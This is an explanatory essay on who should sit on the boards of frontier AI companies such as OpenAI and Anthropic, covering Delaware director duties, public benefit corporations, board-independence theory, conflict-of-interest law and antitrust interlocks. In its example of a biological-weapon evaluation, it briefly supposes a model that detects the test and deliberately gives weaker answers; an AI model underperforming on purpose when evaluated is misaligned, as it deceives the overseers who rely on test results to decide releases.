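# Who should sit on the board of an AI company, and how directors' conflicts of interest should be handled

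## What a board of directors does at an AI company

A company's board of directors chooses its chief executive, approves its largest decisions and answers to its owners for how the company behaves. A director is a voting member of the board. Sam Altman, for instance, is both chief executive of OpenAI and one of its directors. The public pays little attention to most companies' boards. The boards of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are harder to ignore because a few directors may make the company's final decision on whether to release a system that could do serious harm. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, Anthropic had seven board seats in October 2026, one of them empty.

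People disagree about who should sit on an AI company's board, including how many directors need to understand the technology and whether businesses that buy AI should be represented. They also disagree about how to handle a director who has a job, a stake or a loyalty elsewhere in the industry.

### What the board decides

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board either manages the company itself or directs the people who do. The board of any large company does the latter. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, the board sets long-term plans and hires and fires executives, and shareholders must also consent to some major transactions.

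A board's most direct power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Microsoft, a major investor in the company, played a key part behind the scenes in his return, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). A board can evidently have the legal right to remove a chief executive without being able to make the removal last.

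Boards spend much of their remaining time on large deals, and AI developers commit sums that few other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's filing for its stock market listing, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Contracts of that size would normally need the board's approval, as would the listing itself. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, with trading on the Nasdaq to begin the next day.

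Boards also oversee risk, mostly by checking that the company has a working system for catching problems. Directors of Delaware corporations must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. An AI developer's risks go well beyond legal compliance and include, for example, a model helping someone break into a power company's network.

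A full board can't do all of this in a few meetings a year, so it works through committees. A committee can have just one director, and the board can give it almost any of its own powers (the main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters that require a shareholder vote). Committees for audit and executive pay are standard. Nearly half of the boards of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, have also assigned AI oversight to a particular committee, according to Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper in *Recent Developments for Directors*, though most of those companies use AI and don't build it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much stronger powers. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI news site Transformer, reported that the committee can order the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release.

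A board learns about the company largely from papers that managers write. Delaware law accepts this and fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen outside experts. But the State of Delaware also says directors should review what managers give them "critically and not accept it blindly". That is easier with a set of accounts that outside auditors have checked than with a safety assessment of a new model. The staff who ran the safety tests work for the chief executive who wants to launch the model, and a director without the right background may not see what the assessment leaves out. A board can hire its own advisers, but at least one director has to recognize that it needs them.

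### Directors' duties, and what a public benefit corporation adds

Every director owes the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to make informed decisions, and courts will usually find a breach only where there was gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, and not for personal gain. A director has a conflict of interest when another interest or duty could sway their judgment for the company. If most of the directors have no conflict and they decide carefully, judges will leave the decision alone even if it turns out badly.

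Directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company, have a further duty because each company is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

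In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter, an ordinary corporation, to illustrate how such companies differ from public benefit corporations. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own the site, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed other considerations.

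A Delaware court reached much the same view in July 2026, in a dispute over MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that the usual test for a sale of control, whether directors sought the best price reasonably available for shareholders, was held not to apply to a company whose directors must balance three interests. The law protects such directors as long as their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The disinterest requirement matters most when choosing directors, because a director with a conflict can't count on that protection.

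Two of MPower's directors held their seats through a lender that was offering the company a rescue loan. Because of this conflict of interest, they recused themselves when the board approved the terms, meaning they stayed out of the discussion and the vote. A committee of three independent directors then took over.

The public purpose is hard for anyone outside the company to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from that purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance it against other interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. OpenAI Group's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all on safety and security matters, according to Transformer's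 report on an announcement by Delaware's attorney general. Public benefit status therefore mostly widens what directors may consider and leaves the weighing to them, which seems to make it more important who they are.

### Who chooses the directors

Directors get their seats from whoever holds the right to elect them. In the simplest arrangement all shareholders vote, and the holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director without giving a reason. But a Delaware company's charter can reserve some seats for the holders of one class of shares, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Much of the variety among AI companies comes from who holds the votes:

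- At Microsoft, where each share carries one vote, the shareholders as a body elect the board.
- At Meta, the founder Mark Zuckerberg owns shares with extra votes, enough to decide a board election alone.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- At Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects and can remove a majority of the board, while a company that the founders own has just over half of the general votes, including those for the remaining seats, as set out in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

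Who sits on a board depends on who has the power to choose its directors. According to loops, before Anthropic's listing, holders of common shares had filled their two seats with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company and run it. Investors with preferred shares had chosen Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had picked people who had made their careers at other organisations. Any proposal about who should sit on a board must therefore win over the particular people who vote on its directors, and they may have their own reasons to refuse.

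Companies and stock exchanges also classify directors by how close they are to the company. An independent director has no job with the company and no material business tie to it, as defined by the exchange or the company's charter. OpenAI has counted Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, as independent, but Altman can't be because he is chief executive. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange generally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. They exempt "controlled companies", as Latham & Watkins' *Independence Day* notes, and Anthropic has that status.

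A board observer may attend meetings and see the board's papers but has no vote. Microsoft took an observer's seat at OpenAI in the weeks after Altman's dismissal and gave it up in July 2024. An interlock exists when one person serves two companies as a director or officer. Vas Narasimhan created one by joining Anthropic's board while chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

### Four kinds of knowledge

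The decisions that reach an AI company's board call for at least four sorts of background. One person may have several of them.

A technical director can judge how AI systems are built and tested. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it scores below the company's limit. Some of the testers think the score understates the model's ability. They may have had too little time to draw out what it can do, or the model may have detected the test and given weaker answers than it could have. Management wants to launch next week. A technical director can ask how many attempts the testers made, and whether they also tested a version of the model without its usual refusals. Directors who can't follow the answers will probably side with whichever executive they trust most.

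A safety director's expertise is in preventing serious harm, from AI or from another hazardous technology. The director's concern is how much danger is tolerable and what margin to leave, more than what a test measured. One such decision is how quickly to hand AI research over to AI systems. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic makes this handover the core of its business plan and warns that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks the handover could go very badly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, which explains his decision to join the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these figures subjective, not the output of a model. A board doesn't have to accept them, but it needs someone who can say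 what evidence would justify slowing down, and who will say it even when a competitor is ahead.

Policy directors have experience of government, regulation or national security. A board might need one when a defence ministry wants to buy a model and asks the company to lift some of its restrictions on use. Someone who has worked inside a government can better judge which demands are negotiable, what the ministry could do if the company refused, and how other governments would react if it agreed.

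A customer director runs or works for an organisation that buys the company's products, whether or not anyone chose that person to speak for customers. Deciding how long to store what customers type into a model requires knowledge of customers' needs. Longer storage gives the developer more material for tracing misuse, but it may prevent a hospital or bank with strict rules on confidential data from using the product. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to data-retention issues with its Fable model, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor. That is one commentator's reading, and it can't isolate the effect of data retention. Still, a director who had signed a large software contract might have anticipated customers' objections to the retention terms.

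### Knowledge and ties

People with this knowledge usually got it from the industry, and most still have ties there. Those who understand frontier models best have generally worked at a developer and may own its shares. Many of the rest work for companies that invest in developers. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon had put tens of billions of dollars into AI businesses by 2024. People who know what customers need almost always have ties to a customer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI recruited the heads of two banks in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Each owes a duty to a bank that might want cheaper or better AI than its competitors get.

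Christiano is also an awkward case, for reasons that have little to do with money. He once led safety research at OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, with a place on its safety committee and an observer's seat at OpenAI Group. The Foundation described him at the time as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body where he had worked on evaluating frontier models. Few people are better qualified to question a developer's test results, but few outsiders have more connections to the parties concerned.

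The formal test of independence covers only some conflicts of interest. The NYSE's *303A.02 Independence Tests* requires a board to find that a director has "no material relationship with the listed company", wording that would not disqualify someone with a large shareholding in a rival developer. A board could apply a stricter test and exclude everyone with ties to the field, but it would then depend more heavily on what managers chose to tell it. Recusal lets the board keep such people, but the director who leaves the room during a decision about a model release or a computing contract may be the only one who understands it.

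## Theory: expertise, independence and representation on a board

A board gets most of its information from managers, who choose how much to share. A chief executive who explains a hard decision candidly gets better advice, but also gives directors the information they need to block it. Economists have modelled this choice, and their model is relevant to whether an AI company should add directors who will stand up to the chief executive on safety.

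### What a chief executive tells a tough board

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that a board has two jobs. It advises the chief executive, and it monitors, which in their model means taking a decision out of the chief executive's hands. Their 2005 working paper sets out the steps:

1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board with some degree of independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence here means how easy the directors find it to confront the chief executive.
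2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns which set of options is worth studying. Sometimes the directors know this too. If they don't, the chief executive chooses whether to tell them.
3. Directors who know where to look study those options and find the one that is best for shareholders. Directors who don't know learn nothing useful. Either way, the board chooses how hard to monitor.
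4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board makes the decision. If it fails, the chief executive decides, after hearing whatever advice the board can give.

The chief executive prefers an option slightly different from the best one for shareholders, and also values being in charge for its own sake. Directors are tempted to exaggerate because they know the chief executive will adjust whatever they recommend, so their advice conveys only a rough range, though this is still useful. But directors who know more also gain more from taking control, so they monitor harder. A candid chief executive therefore gets better advice but runs a greater risk of losing control, and that risk grows with the board's independence.

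The chief executive shares the information when

V₀ − V ≥ I × V × (b − V)

V₀ is the uncertainty about the best option when the board has no useful advice, and V is the uncertainty left after good advice. I is the board's independence, and b is the value the chief executive puts on staying in control. The left side is the gain from advice. On the right, I × V is the extra chance that the board takes over, and b − V is how much the chief executive would lose if it did.

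An invented example shows how sharply a chief executive's behaviour can change with the board's independence. Suppose the best option lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the chief executive's favourite is 0.05 away from it, and b is 8. Good advice then cuts the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.016, a gain of 0.067. With a board of independence 0.5, the chief executive loses 0.064 by being candid, which is less than the gain, and so tells the board everything. With a fully independent board the loss is 0.127, and the chief executive keeps quiet. If the directors had no other way of finding out, shareholders' expected loss from a poor choice is 0.018 with the less independent board and 0.086 with the fully independent one.

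Shareholders gain from a less independent board only when the chief executive cares moderately about control, though. A chief executive who cares little about it will be candid even with a fully independent board. One who cares a great deal would be candid only with a board so weak that shareholders do better with a tough board that is told little.

An outspoken safety director makes the board more independent in this sense, whatever ties the director has. So adding several could backfire. The chief executive might start bringing the board a finished launch plan instead of the staff's arguments about whether to launch, and directors might not notice the change.

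I × V, however, comes from a model in which the board can learn only from the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira consider letting the board punish a chief executive who withholds information, but set the idea aside partly because directors with little time may not know what information they need. A good safety or technical director does know, and can ask for specific test results. A right to question the testers without the chief executive present would help in the same way, as would an outside evaluation sent directly to the board. It seems sensible to give tough directors these rights when they are appointed, because toughness alone gives the chief executive a reason to withhold information.

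The model also counts only shareholders' losses. If a bad release could seriously harm people outside the company, a board that cares about them should accept somewhat worse advice in return for a better chance of stopping such a release.

Another option is to separate the board's advising and monitoring roles. In countries where one board manages and another supervises, a chief executive can talk freely to advisers who have no power to take over. Adams and Ferreira suggest that a committee, such as an audit committee, can partly separate the roles within a single board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might work that way, but only partly, since its members are also directors and presumably bring what they learn in one role to the other.

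These theories are difficult to test. Researchers have measured what expert directors do in other industries, but Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach caution in a survey that who sits on a board and what the board does are linked. A company with a secretive chief executive may end up with tough directors because of the secrecy, and a simple comparison would then make it look as if the directors had caused it.

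### Knowledge and votes after a recusal

In the model, independence helps little if the board is uninformed. With the numbers above, an uninformed board that takes over the decision removes the chief executive's bias but has to guess at the best option, so the expected loss falls only from 0.086 to 0.083. Recusal can similarly leave a real board with less bias but too little knowledge to choose well.

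A hypothetical board of nine consists of the chief executive, three technical directors, a safety director, a policy director, a customer director and two people from finance. Management proposes a multi-year contract for computing power. One technical director advises the cloud company that would supply it, and another owns a large stake in the maker of the chips. Both recuse themselves, and a simple majority of those voting decides.

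| | Full board | After two recusals |
|---|---|---|
| Directors voting | 9 | 7 |
| Technical directors among them | 3 | 1 |
| Votes needed to approve the contract | 5 | 4 |
| Other directors whom united technical directors must win over to defeat it | 2 | 3 |

The board can still act, and no one voting has ties to the supplier. But technical directors' share of the votes has fallen from a third to a seventh, and the one who remains needs more allies to win a vote than all three together did.

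The loss of knowledge is probably worse than the loss of votes. Suppose the contract has a technical flaw, such as chips that suit today's models but not the ones the company plans to train in three years. If each technical director has a 60% chance of noticing it, and they judge independently, at least one of three will notice it 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a single director. People with similar careers tend to have similar blind spots, so 94% is too high, but three directors are still more likely to notice the flaw than one. The other six directors also lose a way of checking the advice they get. When three experts disagree, the other directors can see that the matter is uncertain, but a lone expert may sound confident and be wrong.

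Replacing the two conflicted directors with people who have no ties would restore the lost votes, but the board would regain the lost knowledge only if the replacements understood computing contracts equally well, and such people are scarce. A board could instead choose technical directors whose ties don't overlap, such as a university researcher, a former employee of a rival developer and someone connected to one cloud company. Most decisions would then require at most one of them to withdraw. The damage comes when several directors have to withdraw from the same decision, which counting each director's conflicts separately doesn't show.

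The board could also hire an outside engineer to review the contract. The review works best if the remaining technical director writes the engineer's brief, and worst if the managers who negotiated the deal write it.

### When customers should control a company

Customer directors' ties raise the same problem, but some people want them on boards for a different reason: customers deserve a say. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the law professor Henry Hansmann offered a theory of when customers should control a whole firm, which he restated in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006).

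Owners, in Hansmann's sense, have the right to control a firm, usually by electing its board, and the right to its profits. They are nearly always people who also deal with the firm as lenders of capital, workers, suppliers or customers. Each of these groups bears costs when it contracts with a firm that somebody else owns, and would bear other costs if it owned and ran the firm itself. The most efficient owner is the group whose ownership gives the lowest sum of its own costs of ownership and everyone else's costs of contracting.

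Customers' costs of contracting are high where a firm has market power. Many communities in the American West own their electricity distributors as consumer cooperatives, which spares them monopoly prices and the expense of regulating prices. The costs are also high where customers are locked in by investments that are useful only with one supplier. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed it to other banks. Those banks grew wary of depending on a company that could change the terms, and Bank of America eventually sold Visa to them.

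Hidden quality has the same effect. Early in the twentieth century, farmers couldn't tell what was in the fertiliser they bought, and sellers took advantage, so farmers set up cooperatives to make their own. Investor-owned producers regained the market after federal disclosure rules helped make quality easy to check.

However, owners with different interests find it harder to make decisions together. They spend more time arguing, and a majority or a well-informed faction may push through decisions that are bad for the group as a whole. Two or three such owners can bargain, but Hansmann finds that when a firm has many owners, their interests are almost always very similar. Farmers' marketing cooperatives, for example, typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risks. Hansmann infers that differing interests cause these problems mainly from which kinds of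 firm exist, and acknowledges that rigorous measurement is scarce.

Among AI customers, developers, the people and firms that build their own products on a company's model, seem to have the best case by these criteria. They have tuned their software to one model's behaviour and must test it all again if they switch. The AI company can also raise prices, withdraw the model or launch a competing product. Developers resemble the banks that bought Visa, except that the banks all issued cards, while one developer may sell a tutoring app and another a tool for finding security flaws. They could agree on the need for long notice before the company withdraws a model, but probably not on which uses it should forbid.

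Businesses that use AI in their own work vary more. A firm that has connected a model to its records and trained its staff on it would find it fairly hard to switch, but a large firm can negotiate price guarantees and support, and protections like these make ownership unnecessary. These businesses' interests also conflict. A hospital may want the AI company to delete data quickly, while a bank may want it to keep long records for the bank's auditors. When computing power is short, each wants to be served first.

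Consumers can usually cancel a subscription and try a rival, so lock-in is weaker for them. They have more trouble judging quality, since they can't easily tell whether a company has quietly swapped in a cheaper model or how it uses their conversations. But they would make poor owners, because they are numerous, come and go, and want very different things from the product. Disclosure rules, like those that helped farmers, seem more promising.

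Market power could change these judgments. Every group's case for control would strengthen if one developer's model became indispensable, and it weakens when several good models compete. Brokers commonly owned stock exchanges, for example, but many exchanges converted to investor ownership as new trading technology brought in competitors.

One of Hansmann's examples points to a particular problem with customer control of an AI company. Hardware shopkeepers own many of the franchise systems that supply them, but fast-food franchisees rarely own theirs. Hansmann thinks this is probably because a fast-food chain must punish outlets that let standards slip, sometimes by expelling them, and co-owners find it hard to treat one another that harshly. An AI company also has to cut off customers who misuse its models, and a board controlled by customers might hesitate to do so.

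These arguments concern control of the whole firm. One customer seat among nine gives customers neither control nor profits, so it wouldn't remove the company's incentive to exploit them. It would have much smaller drawbacks than customer control, but it might achieve little beyond an early warning.

### Directors and the people who can't remove them

The case for giving customers a seat is stronger if ordinary directors won't look after them, as Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. By stakeholders they mean everyone with an interest in a company apart from its shareholders. At the end of 2019, 32 American states had laws that let directors consider stakeholders' interests, and 31 of those laws named customers. Directors have little reason to use this freedom, because only shareholders can vote them out. Directors may also be paid largely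 in shares, which made up 56% of outside directors' average pay at twenty large companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, a business lobby.

Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel also studied more than a hundred company sales under these state laws. The companies' leaders bargained for shareholders and themselves, and generally got nothing for other groups.

Bebchuk and Tallarita think that giving each group its own directors wouldn't solve the problem. Someone would have to decide how many seats each group gets. Customers, who change all the time, would need a way to vote and a way to keep their directors loyal after the election. The other directors could still outvote them, and a board of rival factions might deadlock. Bebchuk and Tallarita would instead protect customers through legislation and regulation.

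William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali reply in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that the present system already fails, because it pushes business leaders to watch share prices and quarterly earnings at the expense of their companies' health and of society. According to Bebchuk and Tallarita, the Oxford professor Colin Mayer objects that directors often have to make hard choices without clear answers, so the difficulty of weighing several groups' interests is no reason to give up. Mayer also thinks a legal duty to weigh these interests would change what directors regard as normal behaviour, even if courts rarely enforced it.

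The argument from incentives still holds fairly well at an ordinary company, since neither reply explains why directors would risk their seats for people with no vote. It is weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors. Those directors don't need to please other shareholders to keep their seats, though pay in shares would bring back some of that pressure. They don't answer to customers either, so what they do for customers depends largely on what the foundation or the trust wants from them.

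### Knowing customers and speaking for them

A customer director can be someone the board wants for their knowledge of what buyers need, or someone customers choose to represent them. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the bank chiefs whom OpenAI recruited in July, are the first kind. They can tell its board how a bank decides whether to trust a supplier, but OpenAI's customers didn't elect them and can't remove them, and a small software firm has no reason to think they speak for it.

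A board can get this kind of knowledge without appointing a current customer. Someone who recently retired from buying software for a hospital group would have most of it and would have no employer to favour. A panel of customers that meets the board twice a year could provide a wider range of knowledge than any single director.

A director can represent customers only if there is a defined group of them, a way for them to choose the director, and a way to replace a director who neglects them. Knowledge can't provide any of these. Developers who build on one company's model could perhaps meet these conditions through an association, but it is hard to see who would run an election for consumers. A company that appoints an executive from one of its biggest buyers meets none of the conditions, even if it describes the appointment as customer representation.

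Neither sort of customer director can represent people whom AI harms but who aren't the developer's customers. Somebody who loses their savings to a fraudster's cloned voice has no contract with the developer, so Hansmann's theory doesn't cover them. Customers' interests sometimes match theirs, as when a bank also loses money to the fraud. But customers often want lower prices, earlier releases and fewer refusals, any of which can increase the danger to others. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask who would elect directors to represent local communities or society at large, and there is no obvious answer. The people harmed can vote for a government, which can regulate the company. On the board, they depend on directors who take safety or the company's public purpose seriously, and they can't remove directors who don't.

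## Law: what a director with outside interests may and may not do

Under Delaware law, every director owes the same duty of loyalty to the company, so a director elected by customers would owe it to the company, not to the customers. A director who serves two companies owes the full duty to both, as the Delaware Supreme Court made clear in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Two of UOP's directors also worked for its parent company, and they had used UOP's information to study what the parent could afford to pay for the rest of UOP's shares. They never showed the study to UOP's other directors.

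Directors may have outside interests. Delaware law mostly regulates how a board approves a deal when one of its members has a stake in it. Federal antitrust law is stricter and bars some people from a board altogether. Charities and listed companies face further rules on how many of their directors can have ties.

### When a company deals with its own director

Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers contracts between a company and one of its directors. It also covers contracts with any organisation in which a director has a job, a board seat or a financial interest. Delaware rewrote the section in March 2025. Before then, as Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* explains, proper approval meant only that a conflict alone couldn't invalidate the contract, and directors could still be liable for it. Now a court can't award damages or grant other relief against a director because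 of the conflict, as long as one of these conditions holds:

- **Approval by disinterested directors.** Everyone on the board, or on the committee that decides, knows the material facts about the director's interest and the deal, including any part the director played in negotiating it. A majority of the disinterested directors then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.
- **Approval by disinterested shareholders.** A majority of the votes they cast are in favour, and they are well informed and under no pressure.
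- **Fairness.** The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders, which the directors may have to prove in court.

Under the Delaware State Senate's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), a director is disinterested if they aren't a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. An interest, or a family, financial, professional or employment relationship, is material if it is likely to impair the director's objectivity.

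Approval by disinterested directors under Section 144 takes more votes than an ordinary board decision, because it requires a majority of all the disinterested directors then serving. In the earlier example, two technical directors on a nine-member board have a conflict over a computing contract. If only five of the other seven attend, they are still a quorum and can approve the contract by three votes to two, but protection under Section 144 requires four votes. If most of a board is conflicted, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal or recommend it.

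Under the section, a conflicted director can help negotiate the contract, attend the meeting and vote, and still have the protection if enough disinterested directors also vote in favour. Delaware law therefore allows a board to keep a conflicted expert in the discussion, which would avoid much of the loss of knowledge that recusal causes, though the other directors would have to discount what the expert told them.

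If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they aren't personally a party. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Anthropic's directors can benefit from this presumption now that the company is on Nasdaq. A director also doesn't count as conflicted merely because a party with an interest in the deal put them on the board.

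A stricter version of these rules applies to deals between a company and whoever controls it. The OpenAI Foundation appears to be a controlling stockholder of OpenAI Group under the statute's definition, because it appoints every director. Approval by directors would protect a contract between the two only if the board had given a committee of at least two disinterested directors the power to reject it. A vote of disinterested stockholders or proof that the contract was fair would also protect it.

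On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 amendment against two constitutional objections. These were that the amendment took away powers that the state's constitution gives the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and that it wiped out claims shareholders already had (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many people saw the amendment as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of moving their legal home elsewhere.

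Judges still look closely at directors' own pay. Directors who set their own pay have an interest in it, so a court will examine whether the amount is fair unless disinterested shareholders have approved it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*. In the case it discusses, the court had less trouble with a share grant that a pay committee had negotiated downward. The committee had used an outside consultant and made its approval conditional on a separate review by the committee that oversees deals with insiders.

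Section 144 is less useful for decisions that don't involve a deal. Suppose a director owns a large stake in a rival developer and the board votes on whether to delay a model. A delay would help the rival, but the company isn't making a contract with it, so the section probably doesn't apply. The general duty of loyalty still does. A shareholder who sued would usually have to show that most of the board had a conflict, or that the conflicted director dominated or misled the others. One conflicted director's vote would rarely be enough on its own. The law largely leaves boards to write their own policies for the decisions that matter most for safety.

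### Conflicts at a public benefit corporation

Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court in the MPower case called the standard of conduct for directors of public benefit corporations "slightly different". But the rules on self-interest are no looser for these directors.

A conflict can cost these directors more. Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and companies often reimburse their legal costs, but neither protection normally covers disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), failing to balance the three interests properly doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Cooley points out that this rule applies only when there is no conflict of interest.

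The same subsection makes a large exception for shares in the public benefit corporation itself. Owning them doesn't, on its own, give a director a conflict when balancing profit against the public purpose, unless it would also be a conflict at an ordinary company. A director with $20 million of an AI developer's shares can therefore keep the protection while voting on whether to launch a lucrative but risky model, even though the director's own wealth may well depend on the decision. The exception is understandable, since companies commonly pay directors in shares and few boards could act if every director who owned shares had a conflict. It doesn't cover shares in a customer or a competitor.

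### Business opportunities

Directors with other jobs also hear about investment opportunities. A director who runs an investment fund might learn that a small company with a promising way of testing models is for sale, and want the fund to buy it.

The leading Delaware case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), concerned Pepsi-Cola. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company that made sweets and syrups and ran soda fountains. He acquired a large stake in Pepsi for himself and built up the business with Loft's money, premises and staff. The court held that the opportunity had belonged to Loft and made him hand over the shares. Under the rule from the case, a director may not take an opportunity if the company could afford it, it is in the company's line of business, the company has an interest or a reasonable expectation in it, and taking it would conflict with the director's duties.

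*Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996) shows how a director can comply with that rule. Robert Broz sat on the board of Cellular Information Systems and owned a separate mobile phone company. A broker offered Broz's own company a licence to serve part of rural Michigan. Cellular Information Systems had recently been insolvent and was selling licences, and its chief executive told Broz that it wasn't interested. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Broz could buy the licence without formally presenting it to the board, though it said that doing so would have given him a kind of safe harbour.

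Both cases depend on the company's line of business, which is unusually hard to define for a frontier developer. The developer might want chips, data centres, software tools, robotics or drug research, and may be able to raise the money for any of them. A director with an active investment fund could have trouble finding an AI deal that was clearly outside the developer's line of business.

Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporation law has let a company give up its claim to individual business opportunities or classes of them, either in its charter or by a board decision. Companies backed by venture capital often do this for directors who work for their investors, who would otherwise be reluctant to serve. The waiver has to specify what it covers, and it doesn't allow directors to use the company's confidential information. A developer could, for instance, waive its claim to start-ups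 that approach the fund on their own, but keep its claim to any that a director hears about in a board meeting. That seems better than a blanket waiver, because the company can rarely tell afterwards which meeting gave a director an idea.

### Seats at two competing companies

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, even if their fellow directors approve. The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, explains that such interlocks are illegal in themselves. The law's purpose is to remove the opportunity to fix prices or share secrets, so no one has to prove that the companies did either, and recusal is no defence.

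The law applies only above certain sizes, which the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) updated on 16 January 2026. Each company must have capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $54,402,000. An interlock is exempt if:

- either company's competitive sales, meaning its sales of products that compete with the other's, are below $5,440,200;
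- either company's competitive sales are less than 2% of its total sales; or
- each company's competitive sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

The dollar figures hardly matter to a frontier developer, but the percentages might, because a large conglomerate could sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI services and still be under 2%. Someone whose two posts were lawful at first also gets a one-year grace period if a change in circumstances makes them unlawful, for example because one company enters the other's market.

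Section 8 deals only with competitors. It doesn't stop a customer's or supplier's chief executive from joining the board, or cover a director who merely owns shares in a rival. Many large technology companies invest in a developer, supply its computing power and sell models that compete with its own, but Section 8 applies to them only because they compete.

Whether the ban extends to board observers is unsettled. Musk's complaint named Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, the Microsoft executive who held its observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024. The two agencies took no position on the facts but argued that an observer can count as a director in some circumstances. In their view, a company can't get around the ban by sending an observer to meetings that its own directors couldn't lawfully attend. They added that a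 company also breaks the law if it chooses someone to act as its agent on a competitor's board. On this reading, one investor couldn't place different employees on the boards of two competing AI developers.

The agencies also argued that a resignation doesn't necessarily end the matter. A former director may still know a competitor's plans, and the two companies might share a director again. An appeals court had taken this view in 1981 in *TRW v. FTC*, even though the director in that case had resigned and promised under oath to avoid such posts.

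In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Musk's Section 8 claim because both people had left before he made it. The judge did not reach the question of observers. He distinguished the older cases because a resignation doesn't end a case that was properly brought, whereas Musk had no continuing injury when he made his claim. Musk also offered no evidence that the interlocks were about to resume. A private plaintiff may therefore have to sue while the interlock lasts.

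Later stages of the lawsuit haven't settled the point either. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late over OpenAI's departure from its charitable origins, and the judge dismissed those claims, as PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI* reported. In July, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported an order that might lead the court to consider other antitrust claims, but the judge had already dismissed the claim about interlocks.

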